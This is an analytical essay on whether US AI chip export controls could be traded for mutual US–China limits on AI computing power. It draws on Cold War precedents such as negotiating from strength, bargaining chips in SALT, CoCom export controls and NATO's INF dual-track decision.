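# Negotiating from strength: can US chip controls be traded for limits on AI computing power?

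## What negotiating from strength claims

The United States restricts sales to China of the advanced chips used to build artificial intelligence (AI). Most supporters of the policy defend it as a way to stay ahead. Some go further and argue that once the United States is far enough ahead, China will accept limits on AI computing power that bind both countries. This idea dates from the first years of the Cold War, when American officials began to argue that a rival accepts restraint only when it faces superior power. Diplomats call the resulting policy negotiating from strength. A country first gains a superior position, expecting that its rival will then accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Defenders of the policy usually point to the missiles that NATO deployed in Western Europe before the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched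 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

### Situations of strength

Dean Acheson, President Truman's Secretary of State, set out the doctrine at a press conference in February 1950. In the previous months, the communists had won the civil war in China and the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. Acheson told reporters that four years of trying to reach agreement with Moscow had convinced the United States that negotiation alone would not bring peace. The government was therefore creating "situations so strong that out of them can be grown agreement", the Otago Daily Times reported the next day in *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression* (1950).

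That June, State Department official R. Love (1950) summarized Acheson's reasoning for a colleague in *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR*. Acheson thought agreements with the Soviet government were useless unless they recorded a situation that already existed. In his view, Western weakness encouraged Moscow to expand, and no agreement about a weak area would work. The United States should therefore first remove the weaknesses by arming its allies and aiding Europe's economies through the Marshall Plan, and working agreements would follow. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reprints a statement Acheson made two days after Love's memo, in which he called situations of strength the only basis for lasting agreement with Moscow.

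Officials made the same argument in secret. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's policy review of spring 1950, warned that if trends continued, the free world would decline seriously relative to the Soviet bloc, and it called for a rapid build-up. In the passage that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, it said that, short of war, only convincing evidence of Western strength might eventually force the Kremlin to negotiate acceptable agreements. The doctrine therefore began as a plan for people who thought they were losing ground.

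Acheson had some evidence for this. The Soviet Union had lifted its blockade of Berlin once the Western airlift made it pointless, and had come to terms over Greece and Turkey only after its attempts to control them failed. But in each case Moscow stopped doing something and the West gave up nothing. An arms limit is different because it also binds the side that is ahead. Acheson's terms were also ambitious. At Berkeley in March 1950, he named seven areas in which Soviet leaders would have to change course, including arms limitation and free elections in a united Germany. He did not say how much strength would have been enough to obtain all that, and it is hard to judge.

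Winston Churchill, then Leader of the Opposition in Britain, spoke of arming in order to parley, and he was more eager to negotiate than Acheson was. In December 1950, after Chinese armies had driven United Nations forces back in Korea, he urged the House of Commons to stabilise the front and then, if the chance came, to negotiate "from strength and not from weakness" (Hansard, 1950). He thought the American atomic bomb was the only leverage that could get the West a reasonable hearing from Moscow. He also defended appeasement, as long as it came from the strong. But he said that "when nations or individuals get strong they are often truculent and bullying", a difficulty that later advocates of the doctrine tend to pass over.

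The Australian scholar Coral Bell wrote the classic criticism, *Negotiation from Strength* (1962), after interviewing Acheson and other former officials in the United States. She argued that the West kept putting off serious talks until it was strong enough, but that point kept moving further away. In *Power and International Relations*, the collection of essays on Bell edited by Ball and Lee (2014), James Richardson explains that Western leaders pursued absolute military strength and lost sight of their relative position, which was already good in the early to mid-1950s. By the early 1960s Soviet diplomacy had narrowed the agenda to little more than the status of West Berlin. Bell concluded that by 1960 the policy had left the West in a negotiating position "much inferior to that with which the process began in 1950" (quoted in the Kirkus Reviews review of her book).

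The moment to negotiate kept being delayed, partly because NATO's members never raised the forces that their own plans required, so by the alliance's own measure it was always too weak. On Michael Wesley's reading of Bell in the same collection, when the balance did favour the West, Acheson's successor, John Foster Dulles, could not use it because American public opinion was too inflamed to tolerate a deal. Bell thought that the slogan shaped policy and expectations and was not merely an excuse for avoiding talks. She also thought that leaders had passed up real choices.

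Her case is weaker because she wrote without access to official documents, and nobody can show from Western evidence alone that Moscow would have signed anything worthwhile in 1953 or 1955. But she did establish that a build-up with no stated end point gives those pursuing it no occasion to stop and negotiate.

### Three claims in one phrase

Bell thought the phrase "negotiating from strength" appealed to Americans because it blended two theories of diplomacy, one that sees diplomacy as compromise and another that sees it as war by other means. The phrase also conflates three causal claims that need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

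Acheson claimed that superiority frightens a rival into settling. The rival fears a future without an agreement and accepts terms it would once have refused. In this account, the stronger side gives up nothing and may keep all the weapons that caused the fear. To test the claim, a historian has to find out what the rival's leaders believed and why they changed their minds, because leaders who signed after a build-up may have had other reasons to sign.

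A bargaining chip is a weapon, programme or restriction that its owner is willing to give up in exchange for a concession. Unlike negotiating from strength, trading a bargaining chip doesn't require superiority. A country that is behind can start a programme its rival dislikes and offer to cancel it. The rival must believe both that the programme will go ahead if talks fail and that the owner will drop it if they succeed. If the owner describes a restriction as permanent and vital to national security, the rival won't believe that the owner would drop it.

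Technology denial, which means withholding goods or know-how so that a rival's capability grows more slowly, belongs to an earlier stage. The claim is that denial produces the superiority in the first place. This claim concerns factories, smuggling and substitutes, and it can be correct even if no one negotiates.

These claims conflict when applied to chips. Suppose that the United States denies China chips, gains a large lead, and then offers to lift the restrictions in return for a limit on computing power. Lifting them would shrink the lead that was supposed to make China willing to accept the limit. If the United States keeps them in place, it cannot offer their removal in exchange and must rely on pressure alone. An advocate can choose either route, or trade away part of the restrictions, but cannot count the same restriction as both continuing pressure and a concession already made.

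### Compute, chip controls and mutual limits

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, supplied mainly by specialised chips. Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, carry out about 3 × 10^25 operations. Half as many chips reach the same total in twice the time, so a shortage of chips slows a developer down without setting an absolute limit on training. Governments are interested in compute because only a few firms can make the chips, whereas software and ideas are easy to copy. The compute gap is the ratio of compute available to US firms to that available to Chinese firms. It is only a rough guide to who has the better models, because a firm with more efficient methods gets more out of each chip.

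Chip controls are US rules that ban or require a licence for supplying advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The US Commerce Department issued the first broad set in October 2022. Controls on finished chips limit the number that Chinese firms can install now. In the longer term, controls on equipment are meant to slow indigenisation, which is China's replacement of foreign chips and chipmaking equipment with its own. Smugglers still get some chips into China, and Chinese firms can also use remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad. Washington can tighten or relax the rules without asking Beijing, so it could, at least in principle, use them as leverage in negotiations.

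A mutual compute limit would be an agreed restriction on AI computing power, or on its use, that binds both the United States and China. The two countries have no such agreement. Negotiators could cap the size of a single training run, the total stock of chips in data centres, or the yearly growth of that stock. They would also have to decide how much each country is allowed. If one country has 10 units of compute and the other has 2, a ceiling of 10 for each would leave the smaller country free to catch up, while ceilings of 10 and 2 would freeze the gap. Acheson's rule that agreements should register existing facts would support the unequal ceilings, but the country with 2 units would prefer equal ones.

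### When both sides prefer a deal

In a simple model of negotiation, each side expects a certain outcome if talks fail. They reach a deal only if both prefer it to their no-deal outcomes. Denying chips to a rival worsens the rival's no-deal outcome, as advocates of the doctrine rightly stress. But it also improves the no-deal outcome of the side doing the denying, which now expects to win the race or at least stay comfortably ahead, so that side has less reason to accept a limit.

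The numbers below are invented for illustration, and higher is better. "Leader" means the side that imposes the denial, and "race" means continuing without an agreement.

| Situation | Race: leader, rival | Limit: leader, rival | Who agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, equal limit | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | Both |
| After denial, limit freezes the gap | 8, 3 | 7, 4 | Rival only |
| As above, but both judge the race 2 points more dangerous | 6, 1 | 7, 4 | Both |

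Before the denial, each side gains a point by agreeing. Afterwards, as the doctrine predicts, the rival would accept a deal worth 4, which it would have rejected when the race was worth 5. But the leader would now refuse, because the limit is worth 7 to it and the race is worth 8. The rival cannot easily win the leader's consent with a concession on another subject, because the race and the limit are each worth 11 points to the two sides together, so there is no joint gain to share. If the rival handed over the whole point it stood to gain, the leader would only break even.

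This changes if both governments come to believe that racing carries a serious risk of catastrophe, because the race is then worth less to each of them. On these numbers, the leader prefers a limit once the added danger is worth more than 1 point. The leader agrees because of the danger, not because of denial, since equal rivals who saw the same danger would also have agreed: each would get 6 from a limit and 3 from a race. Denial gets the leader better terms, 7 instead of 6, but makes the leader itself less willing to agree.

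Churchill's change of mind fits the pattern. Ruane (2023), in *Churchill and the Soviet Union, 1945–55*, finds that in 1947 and 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, Churchill privately urged an American ultimatum, with atomic attack on Soviet cities if Stalin refused Western terms. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Truman announced work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The West's lead had shrunk and the danger had grown, and within weeks Churchill was calling for "a parley at the summit". President Eisenhower turned him down in 1953. Britain, the ally that wanted to talk, had more to fear from a breakdown, because Soviet bombers could reach it but not North America. But Eisenhower's stated reason was that Stalin's death had not changed the basic hostility of Soviet policy, so we can't say that geography decided the matter.

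The table assumes that the leader keeps its controls. If it instead lifts them as its side of the bargain, and this restores the equal limit, each side gets 6. With 2 points of added danger, the leader also gets 6 from racing, so it has no reason to prefer the deal. The leader would have to fear the race more to trade away its whole lead than to freeze it. A partial trade would fall in between.

Timing also matters, which brings the model back to Bell. Leaving the extra danger aside, if both sides expect the rival to make its own chips and catch up completely, the race is again worth 5 to each. The leader would now gladly freeze the gap and take 7, but the rival would refuse because it would get only 4. If the values move in a straight line from 8 and 3 back to 5 and 5, both sides accept the frozen gap only while they expect the rival to recover between a third and a half of the lost ground.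 The width of that window means little because it depends on invented numbers. The more general result is that the leader sees no need for a deal early on and the rival sees none later, so a leader that waits for its lead to peak will be least willing to accept a limit when that point comes.

Governments do not follow this arithmetic exactly. Bell wrote that "the prospect of loss is a stronger motive in international affairs" than the hope of gain. Wesley notes that this anticipated by nearly two decades what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky would name loss aversion. Loss aversion makes it harder for both sides to agree to freeze the gap. The rival compares an offer of 4 with the 5 it had before the denial, and may prefer to fight for the difference, while the leader compares 7 with the 8 it has just won.

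Proof that China is short of chips would therefore settle only the claim about denial. For the shortage to lead to a limit, China's leaders must also expect it to last, since a country that expects to have its own supply in a few years can wait. The United States must still want a limit once it is ahead, which in the model requires American leaders to fear the race itself, or its cost, more than they value the lead. For the controls to be traded for a limit, Washington must be ready to lift some of them, and Beijing must believe that it is. Each side must also be able to check that the other is keeping the bargain, or the values in the limit column will not hold. The historical precedents support the claim only if the rival settled because of the pressure, rather than for reasons that would have led it to settle anyway.

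## Weapons built to be traded and technology withheld, 1949 to 1994

Trading chip controls for a compute limit would combine two separate Cold War practices. American governments funded some weapons partly so that they could give them up in arms talks. For 45 years, they and their allies also withheld technology from communist countries through CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western export controls. Bargaining with weapons produced one important trade, the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The export controls hampered the Soviet Union, though it is hard to say by how much. When Washington used trade as leverage, it usually wanted something other than an arms limit.

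### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

In the spring of 1969 the Nixon administration announced Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would use nuclear-armed interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, describes a plan for 12 sites that would guard against an accidental Soviet launch or a small Chinese attack. Some would also protect American intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in their silos. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting that March, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard said there was "No simple rationale or basis for going ahead".

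Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, knew that the system worried Moscow, and they hoped to trade it for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. At this stage it was still more than a bargaining chip. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a complete ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective. But the bargaining argument helped to persuade a reluctant Congress. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, to stop spending on Safeguard but leave research on other missile defences alone, according to *Key Vote 91st Congress*, from the roll-call database Voteview. Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against the amendment. It would have failed on the tie anyway, but would have passed if one more senator had sided with Smith. A milder amendment,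 which allowed research but forbade deployment, lost by 49 to 51 the same day, according to Voteview.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November. In April 1970 the Americans offered, as one option, to limit each country's missile defences to its capital. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which they could have used to justify asking Congress for more sites. The Soviet delegation showed interest. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that the news would leak and damage Safeguard in Congress. In August Moscow strongly reaffirmed that it would accept defences around the capitals only. So the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to a strict limit on missile defences when the United States had hardly begun to build any.

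CIA analysts noted in August 1970 that the Soviets had already scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they saw that a determined attacker could overwhelm the system. Kissinger's staff were just as pessimistic about Safeguard, the American system. In January 1971 two of them estimated that four sites would save only about ten more Minuteman ICBMs than no defence would, against the worst Soviet threat they foresaw for 1979. They still recommended continuing the programme because it might influence the Soviet position. Kissinger admitted in private that August that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He wanted to keep asking for them because the administration had already told Congress it needed them, and because they would put pressure on the Soviets to negotiate.

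If Safeguard secured any concession, it was probably a freeze on offensive missiles. Moscow wanted to deal with defences first and, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*, formally proposed this in December 1970. Washington refused to separate the two subjects, and in May 1971 the Soviets agreed to negotiate them together. The resulting five-year Interim Agreement held the Soviet Union to 1,618 ICBMs and the United States to 1,054. It isn't clear how many more the Soviets would have built without the agreement. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared by Kissinger's office to help sell the agreements, conceded that perhaps the Soviets "did not intend to go above present numbers". The notes acknowledged that Congress would never have funded the full Safeguard system, and that even the four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip.

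Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972 (Lang, 2017, *SMDC History*). It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one at an ICBM field, with 100 interceptors at each. It banned any defence of the whole national territory and any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and it restricted the radars that could have supported a wider defence. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviets kept their site at Moscow, and the Americans kept theirs at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed down.

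This is the strongest case for the bargaining-chip theory, but an odd one, because few Americans wanted the weapon being traded. *The bargaining chip theory*, a 1982 article in The Christian Science Monitor by a former participant in such negotiations, argued that this was the only time the United States had ever traded away a bargaining chip, and that Congress and the public had strongly opposed paying for it. Safeguard's unpopularity let Nixon give up most of it without a fight at home, but it also made the threat to build it less convincing, since Soviet diplomats could read about the Senate votes in the newspapers.

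### The warheads left out of SALT

The United States also knew how to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, which the Soviet Union did not. This technology was called the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. According to Kissinger's briefing notes, MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without adding any missiles.

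*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) shows that State Department officials wanted to ban MIRVs, while the White House and the Pentagon did not. The Americans proposed limiting testing and deployment, with on-site inspections, and the Soviets proposed limiting production and deployment, without inspections. Each proposal favoured the side that made it. The Americans had already tested their MIRVs, and their proposal would have stopped the Soviets from testing theirs, whereas the Soviet proposal would have left Moscow free to test. The two sides did not agree, and SALT I left MIRVs unlimited. Kissinger's office blamed the Soviets for the failure, but in the same notes it listed the agreements' lack of effect on the American MIRV programme as a merit.

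The Soviet Union tested its first MIRV in August 1973. Soviet ICBMs were much bigger than American ones and could eventually carry more or heavier warheads. By the autumn of 1974 James Schlesinger, now Defense Secretary, was warning President Ford's National Security Council that an accurate Soviet strike might leave only 100 Minuteman missiles. Kissinger and the director of the CIA replied that American submarines and bombers would survive to retaliate, according to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history.

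By then Washington had tried to negotiate from what remained of its lead. In June 1974 Nixon proposed a ceiling of 1,100 MIRVed launchers for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union, and Moscow refused. That November Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on 1,320 each, far more than either had at the time. Kieninger calls the episode the "MIRV mistake" and judges it self-defeating. He is probably right about the consequences, but nobody can show that Moscow would have accepted in 1970 a ban that the Americans could verify. Much as in the simple bargaining model, the United States saw little reason to limit MIRVs while only it had them, and the Soviet Union refused unequal terms once it could expect to catch up.

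### How the cruise missile found its owners

Within a month of the SALT I signing, Laird asked for money to develop a long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that flies low to avoid radar. The submarine version, later named Tomahawk, was about 20 feet long, could fly more than 2,000 miles, and looked roughly as big as a seagull on radar. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, found that neither Laird nor his director of research could convincingly explain what it was for. He also found clear evidence that the Americans had wanted the missile partly as a bargaining chip. Early in SALT I the Soviets had apparently refused to discuss their own naval cruise missiles, and US officials concluded that the Soviets had no reason to reconsider until the United States had some too.

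The Pentagon official William Clements gave a different account in a 1977 interview, which Michael Krepon reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Cruise Missiles* (2010). Clements recalled that the programme began when Kissinger approved his suggestion at a National Security Council meeting. But Clements joined the Pentagon only in 1973, after Laird had made his request, so he cannot have started the programme. He may have revived it. Krepon, too, describes the weapon as a negotiating manoeuvre that later proved militarily useful.

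The cruise missile worked as a bargaining chip, but the Pentagon increasingly wanted to keep it. By early 1975 the Soviets were deeply worried about cruise missiles, which they could not yet match. Their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained to Kissinger that August about "11,000 free warheads" that no ceiling would count. Schlesinger wanted sea-launched missiles for small nuclear strikes, for instance against the port of Murmansk if the Soviets invaded northern Norway, and he expected the conventionally armed version to be a major weapon of the next decade. "We cannot abandon these types of weapons," he said. Kissinger grew increasingly irritated as the military kept thinking of new places to put the missile. "Two years ago, I couldn't even get Defense to agree" to put it on an aircraft, he told his staff in 1975, according to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*.

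In January 1976, Kissinger was in Moscow trying to finish a second SALT treaty. He wanted to accept limits on ship-launched cruise missiles in return for limits on a Soviet bomber, the Backfire. With General George Brown away, Admiral James Holloway, the head of the Navy, spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the White House. Accounts differ on what he told President Ford. According to minutes quoted in the Department of Defense history, Holloway said that the Navy had no programme for putting long-range cruise missiles on surface ships and did not think much of the idea. Ford, who had been offering the Soviets limits on those missiles, replied that he was "dumbfounded". Writing some 30 years later, Holloway remembered telling Ford that the missile's potential for the Navy was virtually unlimited. He recalled that the Chiefs then met and unanimously opposed the deal, and that Ford would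 not go ahead without their support.

The minutes are better evidence of what Holloway said. They also suggest that the Pentagon had been offering to give up something it did not plan to build, which is a small concession. The two versions are easier to reconcile on the outcome. The military did not support the bargain, and Ford, who was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, did not get his treaty. President Carter signed SALT II in 1979, with a protocol that forbade the deployment of long-range sea-launched and ground-launched cruise missiles until the end of 1981, which was before the United States planned to deploy any. The Senate never ratified the treaty. The ground-launched version became part of NATO's 1979 missile decision, and the Navy kept the Tomahawk.

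A weapons programme gains defenders before it can be traded. To frighten the other side, a government has to spend money on engineers, test flights and factories, and the armed services begin to include the weapon in their plans. If the rival seems alarmed, the services reasonably take this as proof that the weapon is good. Huisken saw this pattern in the cruise missile talks, where American enthusiasm for the missile increasingly restricted what negotiators could offer. The services also influence whether a treaty is approved, because it needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and senators ask the Joint Chiefs for their opinion, as Holloway reminded Ford.

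By 1977 the practice was familiar enough for two political scientists, Bresler and Gray, to write an article about it, *The bargaining chip and SALT*. The former negotiator who wrote in The Christian Science Monitor in 1982 said that virtually every strategic weapon of the SALT decade had at some point been called a bargaining chip, and that the United States had gone on to deploy them all in quantity. He exaggerated, since Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 (Reagan later brought it back). Keeping a bargaining chip is also not necessarily a mistake. The Tomahawk became one of the Navy's main conventional weapons, and in 1988 Kissinger told Holloway that he was no longer sure the admiral had been wrong. But it still hindered arms control, because Washington became less willing to trade away a weapon as it proved more useful.

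### CoCom's lists and vetoes

Technology denial had started two decades earlier, for a different purpose. CoCom's founders, who included the United States, Britain and France, agreed on its framework in November 1949, and it began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. They set it up to keep strategic goods out of communist hands, not to negotiate with Moscow. Joining was voluntary. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says it is doubtful that the members ever wrote their agreement down. Each government enforced the rules through its own laws, and CoCom had no power to punish one that did not.

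The members kept three lists. The first two covered munitions and nuclear materials, and neither caused much argument. The third covered industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment, and divided them into three grades. Members needed special permission to sell the most sensitive items. They could sell the second grade up to a fixed quantity, and the third in any quantity if they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

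A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its own government to request an exception. Delegates met every week to consider the requests, and approval had to be unanimous, so any member could veto another's sale. The unanimity rule gave the United States considerable control over its allies' exports, but it also meant that Washington could not promise Moscow a general relaxation of the embargo without first persuading every other member.

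At first, the allies had strong reasons to go along with US export controls. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. A US law, the Battle Act, threatened to cut off aid to any country that sold forbidden goods to the communist bloc. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2 billion and the trade had grown to nearly $2.5 billion. Washington never carried out the threat. When an ally broke the rules, the president could keep aid flowing by certifying that stopping it would harm American security.

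The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958, and the leverage shrank with it. Some of the reduction followed the end of the fighting and a slight thaw with Moscow. The rest came because European governments wanted to sell more. In 1957 the members also dropped the extra restrictions they had imposed on China during the war.

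Yet CoCom survived, and in the late 1970s the Europeans and Japanese still found it useful, even though Washington could no longer force them to take part. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how the members managed to cooperate effectively. The United States had the longest control list and a reputation for strictness, but by the 1970s its own companies were behind about half of all exception requests (500 of 1,035 in 1978), largely because they led the world in computers.

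### What denial did to Soviet computing

Soviet computing fell behind partly because of the controls. Cappiello, in *Minding the Gap*, concludes that Western controls and the Soviet policies adopted in response widened the technology gap far more than either side anticipated. The effects of the two are hard to separate. In the late 1960s Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of developing their own designs, which committed much of the industry to trailing IBM by several years. If the planners had been able to buy IBM computers freely, they might have chosen differently, or Soviet computing might have fallen behind anyway.

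Many Western computers still reached the Soviet Union, some with permission and others without. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, describes front companies, false customs declarations and shipments through third countries. In 1983, smugglers diverted American VAX computers that helped Soviet missile and aerospace designers. Galeev and Sastry think the Soviets' more serious weakness was what they did with computers after getting them. A truck factory, a weapons plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM model, and ministries sent several intelligence agencies after identical machines. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but elsewhere they call its results mixed, which fits the evidence better. CoCom made computers scarcer and more expensive for the Soviets, and the planned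 economy then wasted many of those they had.

None of this is direct evidence of whether withholding technology made Moscow more willing to limit its weapons. Although the Soviet Union was well behind in computing during the 1970s, it put MIRVs on its missiles and built several new types of ICBM. Schlesinger and Kissinger were arguing about those missiles.

### Three attempts at leverage

Nixon and Kissinger wanted to tie trade and arms talks to Soviet behaviour elsewhere, especially in Vietnam and the Middle East. They had to drop this condition for arms talks early. According to an insider's account in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, the administration faced growing pressure to start SALT "in effect unconditionally". It could still offer trade as a reward, and in October 1972 the two governments signed an agreement that would have given Soviet goods the lower tariffs that applied to most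 countries.

Congress then added its own condition through an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wrote it chiefly with Soviet Jews in mind, and it denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Quiet pressure had already led Moscow to stop collecting a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants in 1973. But the public demand was humiliating, and the reward was small because Congress had capped new credits at $300 million over four years. Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although the decline had started before the law passed.

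The amendment was very hard to remove. The Soviet Union allowed mass emigration from 1989 and ceased to exist in 1991, but Congress did not repeal it for Russia until 2012. A trade restriction, like a missile, can gain domestic supporters who want to keep it. In this case they were legislators who tied the amendment to new grievances.

The next attempt set the United States against its allies. In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The following June he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to European companies that used American technology under licence. European governments were furious, particularly because the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Britain and France ordered their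 companies to honour the contracts. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, after obtaining concessions from the allies rather than from Moscow. The allies promised to study tighter controls and to sign no new gas contracts in the meantime. The Soviets completed the pipeline, and martial law in Poland formally lasted until July 1983.

The last case began with smuggling in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the Soviets with computer-controlled machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The sellers described the goods as older models or civilian spare parts and shipped them directly to the Soviet Union. The affair became public in 1987 and outraged American politicians, some of whom were already angry about Japanese competition. Galeev and Sastry say that the machines made Soviet submarines quieter, but how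 much they contributed is disputed because the submarines had started to become quieter before the tools arrived.

Galeev and Sastry also write that Washington banned all imports of Toshiba products, but the law Congress passed in 1988 was narrower. It barred imports from the subsidiary, Toshiba Machine, for three years and shut the parent company out of US government contracts for the same period. Japan and Norway tightened their own enforcement. The pressure on allies was quite successful, and it repaired some of the damage from the pipeline quarrel. Washington was trying to reduce the number of machines Moscow stole, and sought nothing else from it.

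### Relief without an arms bargain

The ABM Treaty and SALT I did not give the Soviet Union any relief from CoCom in exchange for limits on its weapons. Nor did the INF Treaty of 1987 or START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces. In 1972, the year of SALT I, the value of exceptions that CoCom approved rose from $56 million to $124 million, but the rise and the agreement probably both reflected the general improvement in relations. Exporters were asking for more exceptions anyway, and the total reached $214 million by 1977. CoCom worked in secret and never published the decisions of its list reviews, so nobody can completely rule out a private understanding. But one that changed the lists would have needed every member's consent, so it would have been hard to keep secret.

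After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington adopted a policy of refusing exceptions to export controls for sales to the Soviet Union. It kept that policy when Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, months after the Toshiba affair had led to tighter enforcement. President George H. W. Bush dropped it in May 1989, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. This is the closest the period comes to a trade of export controls for Soviet restraint, and the restraint was withdrawal from an occupied country rather than a limit on weapons. In 1985 CoCom also eased controls on technology sales to China, which the West wanted as a counterweight to Moscow, without asking for limits on Chinese weapons in return.

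The controls would have been awkward to use as a bargaining chip. Western governments justified them by saying that the restricted goods would strengthen the Soviet armed forces. By that reasoning, lifting them in exchange for a limit on missiles would have helped those forces in one way while restraining them in another. Companies and allied governments were also already pressing for the controls to be relaxed, so Moscow could hope to get some relaxation without conceding anything.

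The West eventually lifted most of its controls without getting anything in return. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the following June CoCom agreed to shorten its industrial list. Western firms were eager for the new markets. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained during the Bush administration that West Europeans and the Japanese were selling technology to Eastern Europe "with almost no restriction". After the Soviet Union dissolved, the United States and its allies wanted to help Russia build a market economy, and it made little sense to keep treating the country as the target of an embargo. They also wanted Russia's help in keeping weapons and sensitive technology away from other states. In November 1993 the members agreed to close CoCom, and it ceased to operate on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work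 in 1996 with Russia as a member and gave no country a veto over another's exports.

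## The missile deployments and the INF Treaty, 1979 to 1987

On 12 December 1979 NATO announced that the United States would deploy 572 new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. In the same communiqué it offered to negotiate limits on them with the Soviet Union. Eight years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of this kind, which diplomats called intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF. To judge the episode as a case of negotiating from strength, one needs to know what each side had deployed, offered and refused at each stage.

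### The SS-20 and NATO's two-part decision

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to replace its old SS-4 and SS-5 missiles with the SS-20. The old missiles carried one warhead each and took a long time to prepare for launch. The SS-20 was more accurate, carried three warheads, used solid fuel, and travelled on a vehicle that could stay hidden until launch. SALT II would count a missile as intercontinental only if its range was at least 5,500 km, so the treaty's limits did not apply to the SS-20, which had a range of about 5,000 km. From deep inside Soviet territory it could hit most West European capitals, but in the United States it could reach only Alaska.

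Four former American officials, Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), write in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* that Washington was not especially worried at first, because American long-range missiles and nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe already offset the SS-20. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was more concerned. In a speech in London in October 1977, he argued that SALT would lock in equality in long-range weapons and leave the Soviet Union ahead in the missiles that threatened Europe. NATO's strategy was to answer an attack at a matching level and threaten to escalate from there, but the alliance had no land-based missile comparable to the SS-20. Some Europeans feared that an American president would have to choose between a weak reply to an SS-20 attack and one that put American cities at risk. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*,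 judge that NATO's eventual decision had at least as much to do with the alliance's credibility as with the Soviet threat.

The United States had nothing ready to deploy. The 108 Pershing IA missiles its army had in West Germany could fly only about 800 km. Engineers extended the range of the planned successor, the Pershing II, to about 1,800 km. The Soviets insisted it could fly 2,400 km and so reach Moscow. The West German government did not want to be the only host, so Washington also mounted the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile on a truck. The final plan was for 108 Pershing IIs, all in West Germany, and 464 cruise missiles spread over West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Each missile would carry one warhead.

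NATO's (1979) communiqué called deployment and arms control "two parallel and complementary approaches", and the policy became known as the dual-track decision. The first missiles would not arrive until late 1983, which left four years for talks. NATO wanted an equal limit for the United States and the Soviet Union that each could verify. It also promised to withdraw 1,000 older American nuclear warheads from Europe. It said it would examine its needs "in the light of concrete results", but it did not promise to cancel the new missiles if the talks went well.

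This vagueness suited allies who wanted different things. Gottemoeller (2007) notes in *Looking Back* that the West German Social Democrats accepted the plan on the condition that the West would forgo deployment if the Soviets made large reductions. British officials mainly wanted the missiles and saw arms control as "the price, not the prize", as Oliver Barton puts it in a chapter of the book by Gassert and colleagues. Moscow therefore heard the threat and the offer together, but could not tell how many of the 572 missiles NATO would give up, or what it would want in return.

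The Soviet government at first refused even preliminary talks unless NATO revoked its decision. It dropped this condition in July 1980, and US and Soviet officials met in Geneva that autumn.

### The deployment and the wider build-up

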